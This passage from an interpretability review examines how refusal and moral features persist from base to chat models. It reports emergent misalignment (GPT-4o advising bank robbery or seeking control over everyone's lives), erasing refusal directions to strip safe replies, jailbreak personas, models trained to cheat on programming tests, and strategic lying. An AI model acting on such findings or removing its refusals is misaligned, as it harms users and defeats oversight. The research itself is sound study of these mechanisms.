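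Some researchers now put refusals into pretraining data on purpose. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. They also rewrote these dialogues as educational articles so that the moral lessons would appear outside conversations too. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding passages of safety reflection to the pretraining text reduced harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in another version, before any fine-tuning. A model trained this way is still a base model in that it predicts the next token, but its refusals are weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

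Refusal rates vary widely among recent base models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral, and suggests safety data in pretraining as a possible reason.

ChatGPT transcripts can't be the only source of refusals in base models. The best evidence is LLaMA 1, whose base model refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pythia 12B, trained on the even older Pile, refused 13%.

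The results from LLaMA 1 and Pythia don't show that training on ordinary text produces the mechanism found in Gemma and Qwen. LLaMA 1's refusals differed from its chat model's, and Pythia often wrote nonsense. Pythia's 100% refusal rate with the longer introduction included many incompetent refusals, and without a matching rate for harmless requests, it can't be used to tell whether the model was responding to harm at all.

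Contamination doesn't fully explain the difference between LLaMA 1 and the newer models, either. Llama 3.1 was trained well after ChatGPT's release, yet erasing the base model's own refusal direction lowered its refusals only from 21% to 17%. In this respect it resembles LLaMA 1. Differences in model family, ability or measurement could matter as much as the date of the training text.

### Base models with known training text

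Researchers can check the contamination argument when the training text is public. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) does this for models' statements about themselves, using Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training stages. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the instruction data used for fine-tuning.

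The small amount of such text in pretraining had a limited effect. OLMo 2's 1B base model learned to write these statements mostly as the words of a chatbot in a story. It described itself as an AI in the first person in 1.8% of continuations, compared with 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning. When Šekrst removed the chat template from the fine-tuned model's prompts, the figure fell to 7.1%.

This is evidence that a few leaked transcripts aren't enough to give a base model a chatbot's habits. The effect could still be larger in Qwen, whose pretraining included instruction data, and describing oneself as an AI isn't the same as declining a harmful request. The template's strong effect suggests that even habits learned in tuning depend on the format, so a base model's low refusal rate on an unfamiliar prompt may understate what it has learned.

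There is clearer evidence that base models represent harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, a filtered web collection, with varying amounts of text added from the forum 4chan. Both datasets were published in 2020, so neither could contain ChatGPT's replies. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. The average difference is small, but it shows that ordinary examples of toxic writing improve a base model's representation of toxicity without training it to refuse.

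*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar finding for individual units that control refusal in tuned Qwen models. In the base models, these units already respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The paper infers that tuning connects the units to refusal rather than creating them. This fits the view that tuning reuses what the base model has learned, but the units' origin is uncertain because of Qwen's pretraining data.

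Where the base model learned to refuse matters less to a researcher applying Gemma Scope to the chat version of Gemma 2, because a dictionary trained on the base model can include a refusal feature whether the model learned it from rejection letters or from ChatGPT's output. The origin matters much more for the broader claim that alignment reuses moral concepts from human writing, because comparing a model's base and chat versions would not show whether it learned refusal from human writing or from another chatbot.

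## The same features compared before and after tuning

Galichin and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning gives a model new behaviour mainly by making existing features activate in different contexts or at different strengths, and that it adds few new features. They call this feature drift. If a base model already has the concepts it needs to refuse, chat tuning could produce refusals mainly by changing when those concepts become active.

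### Similar activations or drifting features

Base dictionaries may work on chat models simply because the two models' activations are so similar. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, ran the July 2024 tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma 1 and took the successes as evidence that a base model and its chat version often have extremely similar residual streams. If two activations are nearly the same vector, a dictionary that reconstructs one will also reconstruct the other, whatever its features mean. The failure on Gemma 1 2B fits this explanation, because the base and chat weights of that pair differ more than usual. But Kissane and colleagues also asked what makes chat models refuse if the residual streams are so alike.

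The two explanations predict different results on tokens where the base and chat models' activations are dissimilar. If the dictionary works only because the activations are similar, it should do badly on these tokens. If features have drifted, it should still do fairly well, but with different features active.

Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of six models on the same 10 million tokens of web text. They kept the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (an angle of more than about 26 degrees). Across the six models, these made up a median of 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers.

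### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

The explained ratio compares the base dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$ER = \frac{\lVert x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{chat} - x_{base} \rVert^2}$$

The ratio would be 1 if the dictionary captured none of the changes from tuning and returned the base activation exactly. Galichin and colleagues found ratios from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.

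A ratio below 1 also guarantees that the dictionary expresses some of the change. For a single token, the reconstruction must contain at least $1 - \sqrt{ER}$ of the change from base to chat, measured along the direction of that change. This minimum is 45% for a ratio of 0.3 and 16% for a ratio of 0.7. The true share could be much higher, because the error may be unrelated to the change.

The intersection ratio compares which features are active in the two models:

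$$IR = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}$$

The ratio's numerator counts the features active in both models, and its denominator counts those active in at least one. In an invented example, four features are active in the base model at some token: "poisoning", "household chemicals", "past tense" and "detective fiction". At the same token in the chat model, the active features are "poisoning", "household chemicals", "warning" and "formal tone". The models share two of the six distinct features, so the ratio is 2/6, or about 0.33, even though half of the features active in each model are also active in the other.

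The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues used TopK dictionaries with 100 active features per token, so if the models share $s$ features, the ratio is $s/(200 - s)$. The models therefore shared between about 18 and 67 of the 100 features. At the low end, most of the active features had changed, but the base dictionary still captured part of what was different about the chat activation.

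### What the selected tokens can show

These results rule out similarity as the whole explanation, but it could still explain most of the good reconstruction scores. At least 83% of tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, so these tokens largely determine any average.

Choosing tokens where the models diverge also makes it easier to get a low explained ratio. If the two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 40% of their squared length, so a reconstruction error of 10% gives a ratio of 0.25. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, an equally accurate dictionary would give a ratio of 5.

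The intersection ratio needs supporting evidence, because different features could also become active if the dictionary represented the chat activations badly. Galichin and colleagues reject this possibility because the base dictionary's unexplained variance rises only modestly on chat models. But that rise is an average over all tokens. If the 2 to 3 points they attribute to the change of model came entirely from 15% of tokens, the rise on those tokens would be about 17 points. Measuring unexplained variance on the divergent tokens alone would show whether this happened.

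It's also unclear how low the intersection ratio would be without any tuning. A feature counts fully whether its value is large or barely above the cutoff, so a small change in the activation can move many weak features into or out of the active set. Replacing a feature with a near-duplicate also counts as a complete change. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing the context or wrapper of a prompt alters the active features of a frozen dictionary more than small local edits do. A useful baseline would be the ratio for two base-model activations with the same cosine similarity as the base and chat pair.

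*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies the chat version of Gemma 3 1B as it is trained further on four tasks, and argues that any change in a fixed dictionary's output reflects a change in the model itself. This is true, but a small change in the model can produce a large change in the output. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, a score that rises from 1.4 to 1.6 changes the feature's value from 0 to 1.6.

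The filter can also exclude the changes that matter most for safety. In the earlier three-feature example, the base activation $(4, 2, 1)$ and the chat activation $(4, 3.6, -0.2)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so the filter would discard the token even though "declining" has gone from inactive to strongly active. Web text contains few requests to a chatbot even before filtering, so a direct test of refusal needs harmful instructions.

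### How many features change

Two studies of narrower training found concentrated changes, whereas an intersection ratio of 0.1 gives the impression that tuning changes nearly everything. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of features at layer 25. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found substantial changes in only about ten features when they trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B to solve maths problems.

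Du, Tang and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. This avoids a weakness of a base dictionary, which has no entry for a feature that appears only after tuning. They define drift as the change in a feature's mean activation,

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

where $0$ is the starting model and $T$ the last checkpoint. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so the drift was concentrated near the output. The features that became more active were mostly for formatting and the layout of reasoning, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of mathematical notation.

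These features also had a causal effect. When answers had to be both correct and in the required format, adding the features' directions to the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early improvement came from putting answers in a form the grader could read, although longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

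The low intersection ratios are compatible with these studies. Galichin and colleagues count which features are active on the tokens that changed most, while a feature that changes on only a few examples barely affects a mean over many. Turning a base model into a chat model also changes it much more than teaching an existing chat model maths. The studies of maths training support the idea that tuning can change behaviour by strengthening a few existing features, but neither examined refusal.

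Galichin and colleagues do not establish how training produces the drift. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues offer one possible mechanism in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. A model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. Some of the drift could therefore be a side effect. For example, a feature for cautious advice might become more active because it points in nearly the same direction as a feature that training rewarded, even if training did not reward caution itself.

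### The refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B

For refusal, the drift hypothesis predicts that some base-dictionary features will be strongly active on harmful instructions in the chat model, largely inactive on the same instructions in the base model, and able to control whether the chat model refuses. Galichin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with their own base dictionary for layer 15.

They gave both models harmful instructions from four public test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For each feature, they subtracted its mean value on the harmless instructions from its mean value on the harmful ones. They then picked the features with the largest positive differences, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's.

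For each set, Galichin and colleagues found the weighted sum of the selected features' directions that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction, with no negative weights allowed. The table gives the cosine similarity between that sum and the refusal direction, and the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the sum did not account for.

| Number of features | Selected in base model: cosine | Missed | Selected in chat model: cosine | Missed |
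|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.10 | 99% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 99% | 0.30 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.37 | 86% |
| 32 | 0.31 | 90% | 0.44 | 81% |
| 64 | 0.34 | 88% | 0.51 | 74% |

With a cosine of 0.51, the 64 chat-selected features miss about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length. The best weighted sum of 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically reach a cosine of no more than about 0.17, so even the base-selected set has some connection with refusal.

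Only 5 of the 64 features appear in both sets. Galichin and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model reuses different existing features. Two random sets of 64 from 65,536 features would share 0.06 features on average, so an overlap of 5 is far more than chance. However, most features are inactive on any given set of prompts, so the realistic pool is smaller and the overlap expected by chance is higher.

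This overlap doesn't directly test the prediction that the chat-selected features are inactive in the base model. A feature that ranks 70th in the base model misses the list but may still be clearly active on harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues don't report the base model's values for the other 59 chat-selected features. Those values would show whether tuning activated inactive features or strengthened ones that were already active.

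### Changing refusals with the selected features

Galichin and colleagues then erased each reconstructed direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful requests. They used a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers to label the replies. Erasing the direction reconstructed from 64 chat-selected features reduced the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as did erasing the full refusal direction. With 64 base-selected features, about 70% of replies were still safe.

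Adding the chat-selected direction while the model answered 100 harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-selected direction. This test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it is less reliable than the classifier used for harmful requests.

The erasure result is surprising because the chat-selected direction has a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. Erasing it from an activation that contained only a refusal signal would leave $1 - 0.51^2$, or 74%, of the signal's strength along the refusal direction. Later layers may mainly use the part of the signal that the 64 features express. Erasing the direction could also remove features for harm that lead to refusal but aren't part of the refusal signal.

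A successful intervention doesn't prove that the features match the model's usual mechanism. The refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared had much the same effect even though they pointed quite different ways.

The failure of the base-selected set is also hard to interpret. Its direction has a cosine of 0.34 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.51 for the chat-selected set, so it should have less effect even if both sets contain the same kind of feature. A fairer comparison would match the cosines. Sixteen chat-selected features reach 0.37, about the same as 64 base-selected ones, but Galichin and colleagues claim successful control only with 32 or more chat-selected features. Closeness to the refusal direction may explain most of the difference between the sets.

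### Why 0.51 is compatible with 0.86

Yeo and colleagues obtained a cosine similarity of 0.86 when they reconstructed the refusal direction with a base dictionary from Gemma Scope. They also used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and selected the direction at layer 15, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.51 isn't due to a difference in model or layer.

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. A full reconstruction uses every feature that is active on the prompts, including those that are more active on harmless prompts and need negative weights. Galichin and colleagues used at most 64 features and allowed only positive weights. Their method would exclude features such as the one for the end of a harmless instruction, which had one of the three largest weights in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*.

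The effect of leaving features out can be large even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the refusal direction were the sum of 200 features at right angles to one another, all of equal size, half with positive weights and half with negative ones. A full reconstruction would have a cosine similarity of 1. The best sum of 64 positive features would reach only

$$\sqrt{\frac{64}{200}} \approx 0.57$$

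Galichin and colleagues' selection method may lower the score further. They ranked features by how much each one's activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts, not by how well its direction fitted the target. The top chat-selected feature has a cosine of only 0.10 to the refusal direction, and adding the second doesn't improve the fit. Searching the whole dictionary for the 64 best-fitting features could raise the score, but it might also pick features that are never active on harmful requests.

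The dictionaries also differ in type, since Lieberum and colleagues use JumpReLU and Galichin and colleagues use TopK. Nobody has published a full reconstruction of the refusal direction with the TopK dictionary or a 64-feature sum with Gemma Scope, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the dictionaries. Together, the figures suggest that a base dictionary can express most of the refusal direction, but only by spreading it over many features.

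### Different models and different prompts

The two feature sets also came from different prompts. For the chat model, Galichin and colleagues put each instruction in the chat template and measured activations at the last template token before the reply. For the base model, they used the bare instruction followed by a line break and measured activations at the line break. In Gemma's template the last token is also a line break, but it comes after tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. A line break after a bare instruction could be followed by almost anything, such as another instruction in a list.

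Some of the difference between the sets may therefore come from the template, since even a chat model's refusal features are much less active without the template's closing tokens. The input to the base version of Gemma 2 2B also didn't mention an assistant, so it contained little that would lead the model to prepare a refusal.

Separating the effect of the model from that of the template requires four measurements, because each model must be run on the harmful instructions both with and without the template. The base model would probably need the slightly altered template that Kissane and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B. Galichin and colleagues varied the model and the text separately in their reconstruction tests but not in the refusal study. If removing the template left the chat model's selected features mostly unchanged, the change of model would explain the small overlap. If removing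 it made those features much more like the base model's, the template would explain a large part of the small overlap.

### Comparison with Gemma 2 9B

Kissane and colleagues found that the refusal direction from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B already controls refusals in the base version. Galichin and colleagues describe refusing harmful instructions as a property that base models lack, which is too strong for this model.

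The direction of transfer may explain why this result differs from the failure of the base-selected features in Gemma 2 2B, which were moved the other way, from the base model to the chat model. In tests by Du, Li and colleagues, transfer from base to chat also largely failed for Gemma 2 9B.

Both failures could have the same cause. A base model refuses only some harmful requests, so the features selected there may be mostly harm features, such as those for drugs or weapons. This could happen even if the base model also has the refusal features that would be selected in the chat model.

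If this explanation is right, feature drift in refusal is mostly existing features activating more strongly and reliably after tuning. Galichin and colleagues didn't test the 9B model's refusals, and base models of different sizes may behave differently. Repeating their experiment on Gemma 2 9B with the prompts Kissane and colleagues used would show whether the chat-selected features are already active when the base model refuses.

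### Whether a reused direction keeps its meaning

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. Their results support a weaker claim, that a base dictionary's directions are useful in the chat model. If tuning created a completely new direction for refusal, a dictionary with 65,536 features could still approximate it as a sum of old directions, and some of those old directions would appear to have drifted.

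The 74% of the refusal direction that the 64 features miss could also include something new. It could consist of hundreds of other base features or of a direction that the base dictionary lacks. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that drift doesn't fully explain fine-tuning. Other researchers, including Minder, Dumas and colleagues in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), look for concepts specific to the chat model.

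A feature may keep its direction after tuning but change its meaning. Galichin and colleagues selected features by their activity and did not interpret what the chat-selected ones respond to in ordinary documents. If most of them responded to warnings, laws and apologies, there would be a much stronger case that tuning reuses existing concepts. If they responded to line breaks or chemistry, like the leading web-text features in Qwen1.5 0.5B, tuning might have reused their directions without keeping the concepts.

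Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that an abstract feature can appear differently in different contexts. They studied whether Gemma 2 dictionaries contain features for answerable questions, and tested those features across several kinds of question. Within a single kind of question, simple classifiers trained on the whole residual stream did better than the dictionary features.

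The same approach could test whether drifted refusal features keep their meaning. A researcher could choose a feature that affects refusal in the chat model, write down what it responds to in documents, and then strengthen it in the base model partway through an ordinary text. If a feature labelled "caution" made the base model write warnings in a recipe or a repair manual, and also made the chat model decline dangerous requests, that would be good evidence that tuning had reused the concept. If the base model's text didn't change recognisably, the old label would be little help in interpreting the chat model.

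## Features for wrongdoing and moral judgement beyond refusal

Refusal is hard to use as a test of whether moral concepts persist after chat tuning, because base models refuse only some harmful requests and it is often unclear what the features behind a refusal mean in ordinary text. Features for toxic speech, lying or unfairness partly avoid this problem because web documents contain many examples of all three. A researcher can therefore find out what such a feature responds to in the base model before looking for it in the chat model.

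### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a base dictionary to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

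The researchers trained the dictionary on the base version of GPT-4o, using middle-layer activations on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active per token. They applied it to the chat version before and after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of incorrect advice in one subject, such as health, law or personal finance.

To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues ran both versions on 44 prompts that might reveal misalignment, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They took the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most and strengthened each one in the original chat model. They then selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

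The most effective feature is labelled "toxic persona". On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage, two captured wartime airmen joke about their attacks, and one recalls firing at mansions and watching the windows rattle. In chat conversations, the feature is active on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction about 96% of the time. Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

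### Raising and lowering the feature

In the main experiments, the increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Adding the feature's direction to the original chat model made it answer like a comic-book villain. For example, when a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The subtraction result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers had selected the features for their ability to cause misalignment.

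Wang and colleagues also tested why training would increase this feature's activation. They strengthened the feature in the original chat model and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Since training adjusts a model to lower its loss, training on bad advice can favor activating this villain feature. This partly explains how fine-tuning produces feature drift, a question Galichin and colleagues leave open.

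The effect is reversible. When a model misaligned by training on insecure code was fine-tuned on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced them to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature became less active in both cases, but after the health advice it remained above its original level.

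The feature's activity can therefore change without a visible change in behaviour. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature was also substantially more active with only 5% bad examples already, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the main test.

The toxic persona feature doesn't detect every kind of bad behaviour, either. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code and answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave misaligned and rather incoherent answers, but the feature was not very active.

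### What kind of reuse this is

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can reuse a feature from pretraining, strengthening the toxic persona when the model is trained on bad advice and weakening it when the advice is good. The concept seems to have stayed much the same, but it now applies to a different speaker. The feature is active in web documents when the text quotes an unpleasant character, while in a misaligned model it is active when the model responds as the assistant, without anyone asking it to play a villain.

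Safety training probably didn't create the feature. The dictionary comes from the base model, and emergent misalignment was about as strong when the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

But both models in the before-and-after comparison had already gone through chat tuning. Galichin and colleagues fairly cite the study as support for the view that fine-tuning repurposes existing features, but it doesn't show what chat tuning itself did to the toxic persona. Chat tuning could have weakened the feature by training the model to be a polite assistant, or left it alone. Running the base and chat models on the same toxic dialogue would help settle this.

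Fine-tuning on bad examples also suppresses some features. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines features that become less active in misaligned models, several of which relate to answering questions or giving advice. Unlike the persona features, which drive misalignment, these seem to protect against it. Strengthening them can make a misaligned model behave better, but weakening them in the original model has comparatively little effect on its behavior.

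Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers traced the features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes a pretraining origin more plausible, but the comparison is again between models before and after misalignment training.

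### Three grades of evidence

The evidence that a moral feature persists comes in three grades:

- **A moral label:** a researcher finds a feature in a chat model and gives it a name such as "deception".
- **A paired measurement:** a researcher measures the same concept in the base and chat models on the same text.
- **A paired intervention:** a researcher changes the concept's strength in both models and compares the effects.

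If the dictionary comes from the chat model, a feature with a moral label could represent something that chat tuning created, so the label alone is not evidence of persistence. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), for example, identifies features similar to those in GPT-4o, but it uses dictionaries for the chat versions of Llama and Qwen. It therefore can't establish whether these features existed before chat tuning.

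A dictionary trained on the base model isn't enough to establish that a feature persists in the chat model. It shows that the base model had a feature worth naming, and activity in the chat model shows that the encoder still responds to something. Without measuring the feature in both models, we can't rule out that it has become much weaker or now responds mainly to the chat template.

The GPT-4o study provides more evidence than a feature label, because Wang and colleagues examined the toxic persona feature in both the base model and the chat model. But they used documents for the base model and conversations for the chat model, and they changed the feature's strength only in chat-tuned models.

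Their evidence on deception is also only half of a paired intervention. They trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests, which made it more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. In the original chat model, a feature that is active when one character lies to another was the second most effective at causing this behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature didn't cause it, so the two features aren't interchangeable.

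### Moral foundations in base and chat models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best paired evidence. It compares the base and chat versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists use to divide moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

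For each foundation, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on breaches of social convention from its mean activation on about 200 short scenarios that violate the foundation. Both sets describe someone doing something unusual, so the subtraction should remove some of what moral wrongs share with merely odd behaviour. They then scored Reddit posts along the direction and compared posts that people had labelled with the foundation to non-moral ones:

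$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{pooled}}$$

Here, $W_1(A,B)$ is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution in the other, and $\sigma_{pooled}$ is the typical spread within a group. A value of 0.5 means the groups differ by about half a standard deviation.

All five foundations were distinguishable in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining and that chat tuning selectively changes it. The differences are small, however. For authority, the easiest foundation to distinguish, a typical base model scored the moral post higher than the non-moral one in about 61% of random pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These results come from the best of dozens of layers for each model and foundation, and that selection may have inflated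 them somewhat.

The effect of chat tuning differed between model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value for care rose by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5 7B all five values fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. The researchers measured these changes at the layer where the base model did best, which puts the chat model at a disadvantage. The increase in Llama is therefore more convincing than the decreases in Qwen.

They also added each direction to the activations of the base and chat models and measured the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, on a scale of 1 to 5. Strengthening a direction raised the score for the matching moral foundation in almost every case. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by 0.41 points per unit of steering strength in the base model and 1.42 in the chat model. The largest strength in the main experiments was 0.2, a fifth of the activation's typical length, so the actual changes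 were only about 0.08 and 0.28 points. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the base version responded two to four times as strongly as the chat version.

Yu and colleagues intervened on the same concept in both models, but they computed its direction separately in each. The base and chat models could therefore both distinguish care from convention using different directions. Applying the base model's direction to the chat model would test this. The truth direction that Du, Li and colleagues computed for Llama passed a similar test, but a model can recognise that a statement is false without recognising that it is a lie.

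The dictionary results have the same limitation. For Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues used Llama Scope, a dictionary trained on web text, for the base model and a separate dictionary, trained on a mixture of pretraining text and conversations, for the chat model. Strengthening the ten features closest to each moral direction changed questionnaire responses in both models, but the features came from different dictionaries. Features matched the moral directions most closely for fairness and loyalty in the base model and for care and sanctity in the chat model. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to tuning, but it could equally come from the dictionaries, which differ in their training text and activation rule.

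| Evidence | Concept | Source of the features or directions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral label in a chat model | misaligned personas | chat dictionaries for Llama and Qwen | *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* |
| Intervention in the chat model only | toxic persona, deception | base dictionary for GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| Paired measurement | five moral foundations | separate directions for each model | Yu and colleagues |
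| Paired intervention | five moral foundations | separate directions for each model, and separate dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B | Yu and colleagues |

None of these studies follows a single dictionary feature for toxicity, deception or fairness from a base model to its chat version and changes it in both. Nor do they test a feature for social bias, such as a stereotype about a group, in both a base model and its chat version. The evidence on harm features and refusal makes it reasonable to guess that features for these concepts also persist, but this needs to be tested directly.

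Fairness is an especially doubtful case. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about fairness overlapped with non-moral posts, and in 12 of the 14 models, fairness posts were harder to separate from authority posts than from care posts. A persistent feature labelled "fairness" might therefore represent rules and institutions more than a sense of what people deserve.

### Moral vocabulary and moral judgement

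Some of the features Yu and colleagues found clearly respond to topics. One authority feature in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B responds to mentions of governments and national leaders, and a sanctity feature in base Llama responds to Christian education for children. Such features could persist unchanged from a base model to its chat version without helping either model tell right from wrong.

The same problem can affect a feature with a more convincing label. Suppose a dictionary has two features that an automatic labelling system has named "financial wrongdoing". One responds to words for wrongdoing and the other to the wrong itself. The values below are invented:

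| Sentence | Vocabulary feature | Judgement feature |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer embezzled from the charity and falsified its accounts. | 5 | 5 |
| The treasurer moved the charity's money to her own account and recorded it as roof repairs. | 0 | 4 |
| The treasurer gave a talk on embezzlement and fraud. | 5 | 0 |
| The treasurer moved the charity's money to its savings account and recorded it as a transfer. | 0 | 0 |

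Both features are very active on the sentence about embezzling, so both can easily get the same label. Comparing the average value on the two wrongs with the average on the two innocent actions shows the difference:

$$\text{vocabulary: } \frac{5+0}{2} - \frac{5+0}{2} = 0 \qquad \text{judgement: } \frac{5+4}{2} - \frac{0+0}{2} = 4.5$$

Running the four sentences through the base and chat models with the same dictionary would show whether either kind of feature persists. Using only the first and last sentences wouldn't distinguish the two kinds, so a vocabulary feature that survived chat tuning would look like a moral judgement feature.

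*The Secret Agenda* (2025) found something close to the vocabulary feature when it used Gemma Scope to examine examples of strategic lying. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples from a game in which models lied, and in selected examples of insider trading. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. This makes sense if the other features respond to text about deception, because a good lie doesn't mention lying, and a player who falsely claims to be on your side may use the same sentence as an honest player.

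The model may still have represented the lies in these examples through other features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B and found that they did about as well with dictionary features as with whole activations, or slightly worse. The dictionary features therefore kept much of the information about deception. But a classifier can combine many features, and it may also learn wording that happens to distinguish the lies in its training data.

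Harm features may depend on vocabulary more in some models than in others. When Yeo and colleagues tested disguised requests, these features stayed much more active in Llama than in Gemma. They tested only the chat versions, so the base models may behave differently.

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o appears to represent the sort of person who would say toxic things. It seems to respond to more than vocabulary, since the airmen talk about their attacks in cheerful, ordinary language, and Wang and colleagues note that the feature's highest activity often isn't on the words that best reveal the misalignment. It doesn't seem to represent a moral judgement, because it is also highly active on a news report about awards that mock sexist remarks, which quotes the remarks to criticise them. A model could use the feature equally well to write a villain, to recognise one or to behave like one.

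## Dictionaries trained on both models at once

A dictionary trained on the base model alone has features only for what that model's activations contained. If chat tuning created a new concept, testing those features could not reveal it.

In another invented example, a base dictionary has directions for "poisoning", $(1, 0, 0)$, and "request for instructions", $(0, 1, 0)$. At the end of a request for poison, the base model's activation is $(4, 2, 0)$ and the chat model's is $(4, 2, 3)$. Chat tuning has added a signal to decline along the third axis, where the dictionary has no direction. The dictionary therefore reconstructs both activations as $(4, 2, 0)$, leaving the whole signal in the error term.

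The result could be more misleading if the dictionary also had a "formal tone" feature with the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Its score would be 1.2 in the base model and 3.6 in the chat model, so with a threshold of 1.5 it would be active only in the chat model. A researcher would conclude that an old feature had drifted, when tuning had added something new.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, and at each token the encoder combines their activations into a single value for each feature:

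$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j^{base} \cdot x_{base} + e_j^{chat} \cdot x_{chat} + b_j)$$

ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The decoder then uses the same values twice, with a separate set of directions for each model:

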